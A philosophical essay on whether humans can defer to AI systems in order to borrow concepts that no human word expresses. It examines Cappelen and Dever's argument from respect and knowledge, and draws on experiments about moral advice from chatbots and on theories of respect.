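# Can humans defer to AI systems? Respect, knowledge and borrowed meaning

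## Borrowing a meaning from an AI by deferring to it

People often use words they can't define. A patient with only a hazy idea of arthritis can still talk about it, and be wrong about it, because the patient lets doctors settle what the word covers. Philosophers of language call this deference. Some AI systems may sort the world into categories that no human word matches, and perhaps people could borrow such a category in the same way, by adopting a word for it and letting the AI settle what the word covers. Herman Cappelen, of the University of Hong Kong, and Josh Dever, of the University of Texas at Austin, put forward this idea in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a chapter of a 2024 Oxford handbook. In the same passage, they raised the doubt that deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more, while an AI may not be a proper object of respect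 or know anything.

Their leading example is a community where average lifespans have been falling and nobody can work out why. Researchers feed a data-mining system all the data they have: medical and hospital records, weather patterns, economic indicators, court rulings, social media activity and GPS traffic data. The system singles out one crucial factor and flags some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as among its carriers. The factor could be a known disease or parasite. It could be a previously undetected disease, in which case the language lacks only a name for it. Or it could be a cause that fits no existing category, such as "disease" or "violence", so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

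### Content that no human word expresses

The content of a word, sentence or mental state is what it represents. Metasemantics is the account of which facts make an expression mean what it does. For instance, the content of the name "Aristotle" is a certain man. On Saul Kripke's theory, the name refers to him because a chain of uses, passed from speaker to speaker, leads back to him. Other theories appeal to speakers' intentions or a community's conventions. People can understand the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs" without any such theory, but Cappelen and Dever think that metasemantics becomes useful when ordinary understanding fails, as it might with an AI.

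Cappelen and Dever use "alien content" for content that an AI has and that no human word or concept expresses. The lifespan case is a fairly mild instance, because the researchers at least know that the system is applying a predicate, that is, sorting things into those that have some feature and those that lack it. A stranger case is a map-making AI that may redesign its own methods as it goes. It might adopt a non-Euclidean geometry, or combine spatial, temporal and political relations in one scheme, until people could no longer recognise its products as maps. Even output in plain English may have alien content. Cappelen and Dever point out that GPT-3's English sentences, if they had any content, could have had a kind without truth conditions, such as a constraint on probabilities.

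In a reply, *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund distinguishes between missing predicates, expressions that belong to no familiar logical category (neither names nor predicates, say), and languages whose sentences have no truth conditions. Eklund would not call the missing predicates alien, because a predicate, however odd, is still a predicate, and a language that contains it has the same structure as English. The lifespan case belongs with the missing predicates.

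Whether any actual system has alien content is an open question. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a later book manuscript defending the view that language models have minds, returns to this question. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only a small fraction of the neurons received a description that captured much of their behaviour. One neuron seemed to respond to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". For another, GPT-4's best description was truth, skin or sun. An odd disjunction like this might be a sign of a content that humans lack. It might equally be a clumsy description of something ordinary, or a sign that single neurons are the wrong place to look. Cappelen and Dever do not claim that the results establish alien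 content.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, also argue formally that a model can have more internal distinctions than humans can describe. They treat the model's possible internal states as an infinite set and a property as any subset of it, which gives uncountably many properties. There are only countably many finite descriptions in a finite alphabet, so most properties have no description. (A real computer has some finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties. Each can be described in principle, but usually the description would be far too long to use.) The argument doesn't show which of these properties a trained model uses. Nearly all of them are arbitrary groupings of states that play no part in what the model does, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can identify the ones that do. Their point about method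 seems more convincing. Researchers usually start from a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and look for its counterpart inside the model, so the fact that they keep finding human concepts is weak evidence that nothing else is there.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, rests on the opposite conjecture. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states it as the claim that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no untranslatable concepts that are vital to their behaviour. If that is right, the problem of borrowing alien content will seldom come up, though a single case like the falling lifespans would make it matter.

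### Bridging and integration

People usually deal with an unfamiliar language by translating it. Translation pairs an expression in one language with an expression in another that has the same content, so the content must be available in both languages. Alien content is by hypothesis not available in both, so it can't be translated.

An admirer of W. V. Quine or Donald Davidson might reply that this can never happen, because some translation is always available. Both philosophers described how an interpreter could work out an unknown language from scratch, by watching what its speakers do and assigning them sensible beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to think this procedure could fail. An interpreter might recognise that the aliens are classifying objects intelligently and still find no human category that divides the objects in the same way. The procedure also might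 not get started, since it needs a subject with beliefs and desires, or rational action, or knowledge, and an AI may have none of these. They suggest that AI systems may be more like tools that help people gain knowledge than things that have knowledge themselves. The later doubt about deference draws on the same thought.

One of the two remaining options is bridging, which means pairing the AI's content with a human content that resembles it, overlaps with it or does the same job. Cappelen and Dever illustrate it with the word "ouch". On one common view, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, whereas "I am in pain" is a report that can be true or false. The two differ in content, but a listener who treated every "ouch" as a report of pain would manage well enough. Cappelen and Dever use the term "communication*" for exchanges of this kind, which resemble communication although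 the parties share no content. Finding the right pairing is difficult because human contents have familiar jobs, such as explaining why people act as they do, and anyone pairing them with an AI's contents must first describe those jobs without presupposing a human being.

In the lifespan case, a bridge might be a phrase like "something similar to an epidemic". That could be useful to a health ministry, but it could also lose what made the AI's category worth having, since the high-pressure system does not have an epidemic.

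Integration is more ambitious, because people would acquire the AI's content and use it themselves. For a category like the one in the lifespan case, they could try to do this by introducing a new predicate and stipulating that it has the same intension as the AI's. (A predicate's extension is the collection of things it applies to. Its intension is the rule that determines, for any possible case, whether it applies.) Sometimes people might learn the rule from enough examples, much as children learn "dog". But they may be unable to grasp the rule however many examples they see. A speaker who still wants to use the word then has to defer to the AI for the rule.

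### What "gloobish" means

Cappelen and Dever invent the predicate "gloobish". Suppose the system has a red light that flashes whenever it detects the crucial factor, and call that factor P, whatever it is. There are two ways to introduce the word by deferring to the system.

In semantic deference, the AI is part of what the word means. "Gloobish" means "has whatever feature the AI is detecting when the red light goes on".

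In metasemantic deference, deferring to the AI explains why a word has its meaning, just as a chain of uses explains why "Aristotle" names Aristotle. Neither the AI nor the deference is part of what a speaker says by using the word, so if the system picks out P, "gloobish" just means P.

In the actual world, "gloobish" applies to the same patients and birds on both versions. The versions differ about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a doctor says that gloobishness would have gone on killing people even if nobody had built the system. With metasemantic deference, this is a sensible claim about P, and probably a true one. With semantic deference, it is false, because in a world without the system there is no feature that the system picks out, so nothing there is gloobish. (Putting "actually" into the definition would fix this, but the word would still be about the system.) An epidemiologist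 presumably wants a word for the thing that is shortening lives, without any reference to the system that detects it.

Semantic deference has the advantage that anyone can bring it about by stipulation, but Cappelen and Dever object that this makes it too easy to be of much use. They imagine stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of Homer's *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can do this in a moment, but will understand the *Iliad* no better afterwards. The new word gives the speaker "thin arms-length access" to the Greek content, and lets them do nothing they could not already do by quoting the line.

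Interpretability researchers could end up in much the same position. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation inside a model from interpreting it. Researchers might reliably locate an internal pattern, learn which inputs activate it, and show that suppressing it changes what the model does, without being able to say what it represents. If they then gave it a label, the label would work like "iliadic", except that they would have a lot of experimental data about the pattern. The data would be useful, but they would not enable the researchers to think with the content themselves.

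So Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference, which would make the AI's content a content of human language. They admit that how to achieve this is much less clear. Stipulation may no longer be enough. Some relation between the human speakers and the AI has to make the human word mean what the AI's output means, and someone has to work out what that relation is.

The recipe also seems to depend on the AI's content being a predicate. English has a ready place for a new adjective, but not for an expression of an unknown logical category or a sentence without truth conditions, and calling such a thing "gloobish" would only disguise the problem. Deference therefore looks most promising for the missing predicates, which Eklund does not count as alien. This limitation matters less than it may seem, because the falling lifespans are one of these cases.

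### The doubt about respect and knowledge

Having said what they want, Cappelen and Dever immediately wonder whether people can have it. Their doubt, set out in steps, runs as follows.

1. To integrate an AI's content by deference, people must defer to the AI.
2. To defer to something is partly to respect it, and to think that it knows more about the subject.
3. An AI may not be a sensible object of respect.
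4. An AI may not have knowledge as humans understand it.
5. So perhaps people cannot defer to an AI.

The original is much less formal than this. Each of its four sentences contains a "may" or a "perhaps", and Cappelen and Dever do not go on to defend any of the steps or say what they mean by respect. Their wording also does not make clear whether step 2 contains one requirement or two. Their sentence mentions respecting the target and then, after only a comma, thinking that it knows more. The second phrase could add a separate requirement, or it could explain what sort of respect they have in mind. If it adds a requirement, an AI's failure to meet either one would block deference. If it is an explanation, respect here simply is thinking that the target knows more, and steps 3 and 4 raise a single problem.

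Elsewhere in the chapter they suggest that a theory might work around the absence of knowledge. They say that knowledge may partly explain why anything counts as content, and that AI systems may not be the kind of thing that can know. One remedy, from their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, is to look for the knowledge in the people who use the output instead of in the system that produces it. Another is to define a broader state of tracking evidence, with human knowledge as one variety and some state of an AI as another. They offer these remedies for the theory of content in general and do not apply them to deference.

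A second doubt, alongside the one about respect and knowledge, is that deference might be the wrong relation for passing meanings between humans and machines, even if people can defer to an AI. Cappelen and Dever say that deference "was only one possible route to integration". The aim, in terms they take from David Lewis, is to stand in the "actual language relation" to the alien contents, which means, roughly, that people really use the AI's language. What this takes depends on how the AI's words get their meanings. If the meanings come from causal interaction among the users of the language, people could perhaps join in by interacting with the AI in the right way for a while. Lewis's own theory is more demanding. As Eklund explains it, a population uses a language when its members keep to a convention of truthfulness and trust: they try to utter only sentences that are true in the language,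 and they tend to believe what others utter in it. Cappelen and Dever suspect that AI systems may be unable to take part in such a convention, in which case integration would be "hard to impossible", and giving up deference might not solve the problem.

### The doubt in *Going Whole Hog*

The chapter is older than its publication date suggests. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, has listed it since January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Its authors may well have changed their minds since then, and *Going Whole Hog*, which they put online in April 2025, gave them an opportunity to say so.

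The eighth chapter, "Speculative Thoughts: Alien Content", keeps the doubt about deference. Its part headed "Integration" repeats "gloobish", "iliadic" and both worries about deference. The passage on the two worries differs only in changing "And second" to "Second". The chapter also repeats the remark that deference was only one possible route.

This is surprising in a book whose main claim is that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, intentions and knowledge. It need not be a contradiction, because Cappelen and Dever open the chapter by calling it exploratory and saying that they will discuss AI systems in general, not just ChatGPT. A data-mining system with a red light could lack knowledge even if ChatGPT has plenty. But they do not draw that distinction when they raise the doubt. They also explain in a note that they extracted the chapter from the earlier paper and left out its discussion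 of alien metasemantics. The remark about AI systems being tools for the expansion of human knowledge still ends with a promise to return to the theme "when we discuss meta-metasemantics", but the chapter no longer includes that discussion or the two remedies for an AI's lack of knowledge. Cappelen and Dever seem to have carried the passage over without revising it, so its reappearance in 2025 is only weak evidence that they still believe an AI might be unfit for deference.

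## What deferring is

Cappelen and Dever never define deference and mention only what it may partly consist of, so it is unclear whether someone who goes along with a machine's output has deferred to the machine or done something else that looks the same from outside. People use the word for both beliefs and actions, and the doubt about whether humans can defer to AI fits beliefs much better.

In epistemic deference, people believe something, or are highly confident of it, because the person or system they defer to says so. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of a student who hears from a prominent physicist that matter has more than four phases. The student has not personally verified that Bose-Einstein condensates exist, but believes the claim because the physicist seems to know the subject. Landes and colleagues contrast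 this with a friend who points out to someone buying a bike that a flashy downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved ride to work. The friend needs no special knowledge of bikes, because the buyer can see that the point is a good one. People often change their minds partly because of the reasons and partly because of who gave them.

Some philosophers say a person defers only if the target's word overrides everything else the person has to go on. Landes and colleagues count any case where the target's word carries considerable weight. Their usage seems better. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that if laypeople should set their own judgement aside entirely, they would have to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. A patient who would stop believing a doctor at that point has surely been deferring until then.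 *Authority or Autonomy?*, a paper on the philosophy and psychology of deference to experts, has a similarly loose definition. It counts people as deferring when they form their beliefs on the basis of expert testimony and, like Landes and colleagues' definition, doesn't mention respect.

Practical deference is acting on someone else's judgement instead of your own. Much of the careful work on it comes from law, where appeal courts defer to trial courts about the facts of a case and judges defer to government agencies. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, adopts a definition on which you defer when you follow a decision you might not have reached yourself. He imagines a high school principal, Jane, who asks her assistant Bob to plan a chemistry lab. If Jane agrees with the whole plan and says she "therefore" defers to Bob, her statement makes no sense, because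 she would have approved the plan anyway. If she has many reservations but lets it go ahead, she defers. She also defers if she knows nothing about chemistry labs, or has no time to read the plan, and trusts Bob to have got it right.

Jane's reservations are a problem for the second step of Cappelen and Dever's argument, the claim that deferring partly consists in thinking that the target knows more. In *Deferring*, a review of a book by the legal philosopher Philip Soper, Schauer (2005) points out that parents sometimes defer to their children, teachers to their students and supervisors to their employees, while believing that the decision they are deferring to is wrong. These people need not think that the other party knows more about the matter. Soper explains much of this deference by respect, so the step's claim about respect could survive, but its claim about knowledge is false of practical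 deference. It is fairer to read Cappelen and Dever as talking about epistemic deference.

### What deferring is not

To rely on something is just to have plans that depend on how it behaves. People who defer to a doctor also rely on the doctor, but most reliance involves no deference. A climber relies on a rope, for example, but doesn't defer to it, because the rope has no opinion for the climber to adopt.

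Deferring also differs from obeying. Dotan explains that someone who obeys an order accepts the other party's power over them and a duty to comply, while someone who defers always keeps some choice. For example, an appeal court that accepts a trial court's findings of fact is not obeying the trial court.

Copying is harder to separate from deferring, because the two can look the same and the difference lies in the copier's reasons. A pupil who copies a neighbour's exam answer just to avoid leaving a blank may have no idea whether it is right. Another pupil, who copies because the neighbour is good at maths, is probably deferring.

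Someone's words can also cause a belief without deference. Suppose a man with a strong French accent says that he grew up in Leeds, and a listener concludes that he grew up in France. The listener has learned something from hearing the man speak, or thinks so, but has not taken his word for anything. Epistemic deference requires the belief to rest on what the target says.

### Informants and sources of information

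The French accent illustrates a distinction that the philosopher Edward Craig drew in a 1990 book about what people need the concept of knowledge for. An informant tells you things, while a source of information is anything you can learn from, including a person who says nothing. A colleague who tells you that it is raining is an informant. One who walks in silently with wet hair is a source of information, because you can tell from the hair that it is raining.

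MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, sets out Craig's account. People need true beliefs about their surroundings to survive, and their own senses supply only some of them, so they need a way to pick out other people worth asking. A good informant on a question believes the right answer and has some property that the inquirer can detect and that tends to go with being right. A community then makes this idea less dependent on any one inquirer's situation. For instance, it no longer matters whether *I* can tell that someone is a good informant, as long as somebody can. Craig thinks the result is close to the ordinary concept of a knower.

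An informant is also "a co-operating member of our species", who, unlike a mere source of information, can understand why the inquirer wants the information. Craig concludes that somebody who has no belief on a question does not know the answer and is at most a potential source of information about it.

This suggests a stronger reason to doubt that people can defer to AI. Perhaps deferring means believing an informant, and an AI system is only a source of information. People could then get information from it, as they do from a clock, but could not defer to it. If that were right, "defer" should sound wrong whenever it is used of a mere source.

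### Six cases

A doctor is the easiest case. Anyone can say that they deferred to their doctor about a rash, and the doctor has every feature that might matter. The doctor knows more, has a view about this particular rash, tells the patient that view, and understands why the patient is asking. Because the doctor has all of these features, the example does not show which of them matters for deferring.

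A thermometer is at the other extreme. People go by a thermometer, trust it, and even remark that it "says" 39 degrees, yet "I deferred to the thermometer" sounds like a joke. The likeliest explanation is that reading a temperature leaves nothing to judge. Inaccuracy can't be the reason, since a thermometer measures temperature far better than a hand on the forehead does. Nor can it be merely that a thermometer is inanimate, since people talk of deferring to dictionaries. The remark about deferring sounds more natural if the speaker had a firm opinion to give up, as when a mother who was certain that her son was faking looks at the reading and lets him stay at home.

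Speakers might or might not say that a person can defer to a sniffer dog. A customs officer who thinks a suitcase looks innocent, but opens it because the dog has sat down beside it, could naturally be said to have deferred to the dog. The dog has perhaps formed a belief about the smell, and its response takes the place of the officer's own opinion. But the dog is not an informant in Craig's sense. It has no idea that the officer is enforcing drug laws, and may only want its toy.

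"I'll defer to the dictionary" is good English, although a dictionary has no beliefs. Perhaps it is shorthand for deferring to the lexicographers who wrote it. Scrabble players' deference is instead practical, since they have agreed to use a dictionary to decide which words count and may go along with it while thinking it wrong. The shorthand has no obvious equivalent for the AI in the lifespan case. Its programmers don't know which factor it has found, so deferring to the system can't be an indirect way of deferring to them.

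A chess commentator who thinks that White is winning may see that the engine evaluates the position as equal and say "I'll defer to the engine". Nobody would find this odd. The engine doesn't tell the commentator anything in Craig's sense, and it has no understanding of why anyone wants to know. But it gives a verdict on the question the commentator was trying to answer, and it has a far better record on such questions. The thermometer has an excellent record too, but assessing a chess position takes skilled judgement, and the commentator gives up a judgement of that kind.

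A chatbot is closer to a doctor in some ways, because it answers in sentences, fits its answer to the question and gives reasons on request. Writers already use "defer" for such systems, as Landes and colleagues do in their title. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Principle of epistemic deference* describes a principle from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true. A chatbot seems to meet one of Craig's two requirements but may not meet the other. Its replies look cooperative and often take account of what the inquirer is trying to do, but whether it believes anything is disputed. It is also unclear whether it can answer for what it says, as a doctor must. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI may be a new kind of case, one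 that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

So the ordinary use of "defer" does not follow Craig's distinction. It seems to depend mainly on whether the target's verdict replaces a judgement that the speaker made or would otherwise have had to make. This is only moderate evidence about what deference is, because people also say that a car "refuses" to start and nobody infers that cars have wills. Someone who believes that only informants can be targets of deference could treat talk of deferring to the engine or the dictionary as figurative, but would have to explain why the same figure of speech fails with the thermometer.

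The system with the red light falls somewhere between the thermometer and the chess engine. Its output is as simple as a thermometer's, but it is about what is shortening people's lives, and epidemiologists have their own opinions on that. If they gave up those opinions in favor of the system's output, they might well say they were deferring to it.

### Deferring by mistake

Cappelen and Dever suggest that deferring is partly a matter of *thinking* that the target knows more. People can think this about something that knows nothing, so this part of deferring doesn't require the target to have any knowledge.

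In 2021, for example, an Austrian politician with no medical expertise advised anti-vaccine activists to take products containing ivermectin against Covid-19. Vets use the drug mainly to deworm livestock. Jäger (2024) recounts in *False Authorities* that people rushed to pharmacies, the media reported serious poisonings, and the drug sold out, leaving horses without it for several weeks. The buyers presumably thought the politician knew something about treating Covid, and they deferred to him even though they were wrong about that.

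Jäger calls someone a false authority if others falsely believe that the person can help them reach their epistemic goals, such as knowledge or understanding. Some false authorities are quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and others are charlatans, who don't think they are competent and may even know they aren't. On Jäger's account, someone is a recognised authority only if the followers' belief is true. Deferring to someone doesn't require that belief to be true, because people can defer to charlatans.

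Laypeople can't easily protect themselves from this kind of error. Worsnip distinguishes experts by status, whom the public treats as authorities, from experts by reliability, who have a record of being right. A layperson can usually find out who has the status, but status doesn't guarantee competence. To check an expert's record, the layperson would need an independent way of knowing the answers, and would then have much less need to defer.

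People also make the mistake with machines. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which participants solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot's advice was faulty, their accuracy dropped to roughly 31 percent. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence, even when its advice was wrong, and participants with more trust in technology were more likely to follow bad suggestions. At least some of them probably thought the chatbot knew the answer.

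The conclusion that perhaps people can't defer to an AI could mean two things. "Can't" may mean that something is impossible, as in "You can't breathe underwater", or that people do it but should not, as in "You can't wear that to a funeral".

If "can't defer" means that deferring is impossible, the argument is invalid. If anyone who defers to an AI thinks it knows more than they do, and the AI knows nothing, then anyone who defers to it is wrong about how much it knows. It doesn't follow that nobody defers to it, because people can believe that an AI knows things even if it doesn't.

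If "can't defer" means that nobody can defer without making a mistake, the argument is valid, because deferring would always involve the false thought that the AI knows more. The worry about respect works in the same way, since people can respect things that it is not sensible to respect.

The people who took the politician's advice about ivermectin seem to have been deferring to him, even though he didn't really know more than they did. Requiring the target to really know more would restore the stronger conclusion, but it would exclude this case.

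The argument has a more worrying consequence for people who accept it. A researcher who is convinced that the data-mining system knows nothing can't consistently think that it knows more than she does. If deferring requires thinking that, she can't defer to the system without contradicting herself, although a less reflective colleague could. This is awkward because the people who would introduce a word like "gloobish" are likely to have thought about what the system is. They could avoid the problem by showing that the AI does know things, or that deferring to it doesn't require thinking that it knows more than they do.

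### What happens when people get advice from a chatbot

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people defer to language models about moral questions. This is a demanding test, since many people dislike the idea of taking moral advice from a machine, and many philosophers think that nobody should simply take another person's word on a moral question. The dilemmas were everyday ones rather than trolley problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all living in the UK, marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

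In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but it was attributed to ChatGPT in half of the conditions and to a fictitious man with a PhD in philosophy in the other half. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 points versus 51.1).

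In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, had a few exchanges with a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, AdviceAI had first given sensible answers to their questions. For the rest, it had given absurd ones, such as telling a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of its advice at 38.0 if it had been sensible and −33.4 if it had been absurd, a difference of 3.44 standard deviations. Yet the final advice, which was the same in both groups, moved their answers to a similar extent, by an average of 18.5 points.

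The third experiment tested whether participants were responding to good reasons, which are equally good whoever gives them. All 663 participants received selfish advice from the sensible AdviceAI. One group read the original reasons. Another read a bare recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to match the length. A third read ridiculous reasons, including the claim that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

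The original reasons were no more persuasive than the bare recommendation. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale where 50 was fully altruistic. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, while the ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The difference between these two groups was moderate, accounting for about 9 percent of the variance left over after other effects (a partial eta squared of 0.09). Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one piece of advice at a time, as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They had not predicted the reversal and urge caution about it.

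The result about reasons is also tentative. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small advantage from giving good reasons. The restatement also contained a reason, since it reminded readers that the laptop could fetch $300 online, which is the main argument for breaking the promise. Still, Landes and colleagues note that Krügel and colleagues, using a different kind of dilemma, also found that adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive. The gap between trust and influence also seems to be widespread. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

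Language models can change people's moral judgements, apparently even without good reasons or a good reputation. This doesn't settle whether people are *deferring* to them. In the third experiment, participants mostly said that the advice had not affected their answers, and rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change them. They may have been wrong about themselves. But a person might also move a slider because the recommendation is fresh in their mind, or because it prompts second thoughts about the uncle, without taking AdviceAI's word for anything.

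The people who had read about interpretive dance are an even harder case. They rated AdviceAI badly, but their average rating had climbed to 0.6 by the end, so some of them may have decided that it knew something after all. Others may have gone along with it while still thinking it useless. Someone who accepts Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that deferring requires thinking that the target knows more would say that this second group was influenced but did not defer. Someone who agreed about every mark on the scale, but thought that deferring only requires giving weight to a recommendation, could say that the group did defer and is a counterexample to the suggestion.

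## Whether deferring requires respect

Cappelen and Dever suggest that people who defer to something partly respect it, and that AI systems may not be sensible objects of respect. But people respect judges, speed limits, their grandmothers and the North Sea in ways that have little in common. Deferring may well require one of these kinds of respect, but that would cast doubt on deferring to AI only if an AI were unfit to receive that kind. No kind of respect seems to be both required for deferring and unsuitable for an AI.

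### Kinds of respect

Most philosophers who write about respect start from the distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect that Stephen Darwall drew in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) gives his definitions. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to restrict one's conduct accordingly. People can have recognition respect for laws, dangerous objects, other people's feelings and persons as such. Appraisal respect is thinking well of a person, especially of their character or conduct, and people can earn it and lose it. A judge who lets a convicted fraudster speak before sentencing gives him recognition respect, but may have no appraisal respect for him.

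In 1980 Stephen Hudson sorted respect into four kinds according to what people respect. Evaluative respect resembles appraisal respect, and is the only kind that centrally involves a favourable attitude. People have it for a colleague's scholarship or for someone brave. Obstacle respect is treating something as able to defeat your plans if you don't take it into account, as a climber respects the weather and a tennis player respects an opponent's backhand. Directive respect is intentionally complying with a rule, a request or a piece of advice. Institutional respect is following the conventions for honouring an office or a symbol, for instance by standing when a judge enters, or by burning a worn-out flag instead of throwing it in the bin.

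People can easily have obstacle respect for an AI. Anyone who has prepared for a game against a strong chess engine has probably felt some. But deferring doesn't require it, since patients defer to their doctors without treating them as obstacles to plan around.

Directive respect fits actions better than beliefs. A driver who turns left because of a satnav's instruction has complied with a machine's directive, but may still be certain that the other road is quicker. A patient who comes to believe a doctor about arthritis has not necessarily complied with anything. Hudson also holds that directive respect has no degrees, because a person either complies or doesn't. Believing something on someone's word, however, does have degrees.

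Deferring does not require institutional respect either. People defer to colleagues by email without ceremony. Machines can also receive institutional respect if an institution gives them a role. Professional tennis players accept electronic line calls because tournament rules give those calls the standing that a line judge's calls used to have.

Philosophers who discuss respect usually mean the moral respect that everyone owes to all persons. On Immanuel Kant's view, people owe it to one another simply because they are rational and autonomous. People who doubt that a machine deserves respect may also think first of this kind. But deferring to an expert can't consist in respect that everyone owes equally to everyone. A patient owes the doctor and the receptionist the same moral respect, but defers only to the doctor about a rash. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci divides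 respect into hierarchical and egalitarian forms, and argues that the hierarchical form is fundamental and that Enlightenment thinkers, above all Kant, introduced the egalitarian one. If deferring involves either form, it is presumably the hierarchical one.

Deferring does seem to require a very thin kind of recognition respect. Someone who defers to a doctor gives the doctor's word weight because of a fact about the doctor, such as long experience with rashes. (Darwall's definition of recognition respect is about deciding what to do, so applying it to belief stretches it a little.) However, this is hardly an extra requirement. Landes and colleagues count people as deferring when they give someone's word considerable weight, so calling that weight "respect" mostly describes deferring again.

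An AI can also receive this thin kind of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who respects one thing because of some feature is committed, other things being equal, to respecting other things with the same feature. If the doctor's word deserves weight because of a good diagnostic record, then so does the output of a diagnostic system with an equally good record. Someone could reply that the relevant feature is knowledge, which the system lacks. That may be right, but it replaces the worry about respect with a separate worry about knowledge.

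### Deference as a way of showing regard

The ordinary meaning of "deference" gives Cappelen and Dever some support. Marshall's *In Defence of an Ethics of Deference in Unhappy Times* relates the most common definition to the French verb *déférer*, in use since the fourteenth century. On that definition, deferring means both yielding to another person's opinion and showing that person due regard.

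The sociologist Erving Goffman made regard even more central. In a 1956 essay, "The Nature of Deference and Demeanor", he defined deference as the part of people's activity that symbolically conveys appreciation to a recipient. On this definition, an act that conveyed no appreciation would not be deference. Goffman was thinking of salutes, compliments, apologies and other small courtesies, but he also included esteem for a person's ability among the kinds of regard that deference can convey, as when someone heeds another's technical advice.

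People can convey appreciation without feeling any. Goffman noticed that they often express a higher opinion of someone than they hold, and may hide a low opinion behind especially careful manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but is respectful to a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. If that counts as deference, then deferring requires showing respect but not feeling it.

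Goffman also allowed the appreciation to be for something else, of which the recipient is a "symbol, extension, or agent". For example, a soldier who salutes an unfamiliar officer is honouring the rank, and perhaps the army. Similarly, people might defer to an AI as an extension of the engineers who built it. Since it is sensible to respect engineers, this would meet the requirement for respect even if the AI itself deserved none. But the engineers don't know which factor the system has found, so deferring to them would neither meet the requirement for knowledge nor give "gloobish" its meaning.

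Goffman's deference is a ceremonial act towards a recipient, and a person can believe something without performing one. A student who reads a dead physicist's textbook alone and believes what it says about Bose-Einstein condensates conveys appreciation to nobody, but has still deferred in the sense that matters for borrowing a meaning.

Administrative law supplies a better argument, because judges have to decide whose judgement will prevail. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus distinguished two ways for a court to defer when it reviews a government body's decision. It can defer as submission, giving way because the legislature intended it to, or as respect, paying attention to the reasons for the decision. *Deference and Reasonableness Since Dunsmuir* recounts that the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Dunsmuir v New Brunswick* (2008), agreed with Dyzenhaus that judicial deference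 requires "respectful attention to the reasons offered". Liston, in *Deference as respect*, reads the majority as rejecting the older picture of submission to legislative intent.

Someone who shares Cappelen and Dever's doubt could build on this contrast. A person who accepts a machine's output without any reasons looks more like a subordinate following orders than someone deferring to an adviser. The data-mining system in the lifespan case has only a red light and gives no reasons that anyone could pay respectful attention to. A chatbot that explains itself would be a better candidate for deference.

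Dyzenhaus distinguishes "deference as respect" from "deference as submission". If respect were part of deferring, the first phrase would be redundant and the second would be a contradiction. Dyzenhaus recommends that judges defer in the first way, and his advice is good partly because they can also defer in the second, which is worse. Other legal writers define deference without mentioning respect. Horwitz's *Three Faces of Deference*, for example, defines it as a decision-maker substituting someone else's judgement for its own.

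Respectful attention doesn't guarantee deference either. In *Dunsmuir* itself, the judges considered an adjudicator's reasons for siding with the clerk, found them unreasonable and ruled against the clerk. The more a judge relies on her own assessment of the reasons, the less she relies on anyone else's word. An epidemiologist who could follow the data-mining system's reasons to the factor it had found would not need to borrow the word "gloobish" by deferring, because she could explain the word herself.

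The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that respecting something involves deference, in the very basic sense of yielding to its demands. Cappelen and Dever's doubt depends on the converse, that deferring to something involves respecting it. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that all murders involve a death doesn't imply that all deaths involve a murder.

### Respect as a payment

Even if respect isn't part of deferring to experts, the two often go together. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argue that natural selection favoured people who could judge which of their neighbours were most successful and copy them. Copying a skill such as bow-making accurately requires spending a lot of time close to the expert. So, they argue, people also evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves with those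 they had chosen to copy, offering praise and favours in exchange for time in their company.

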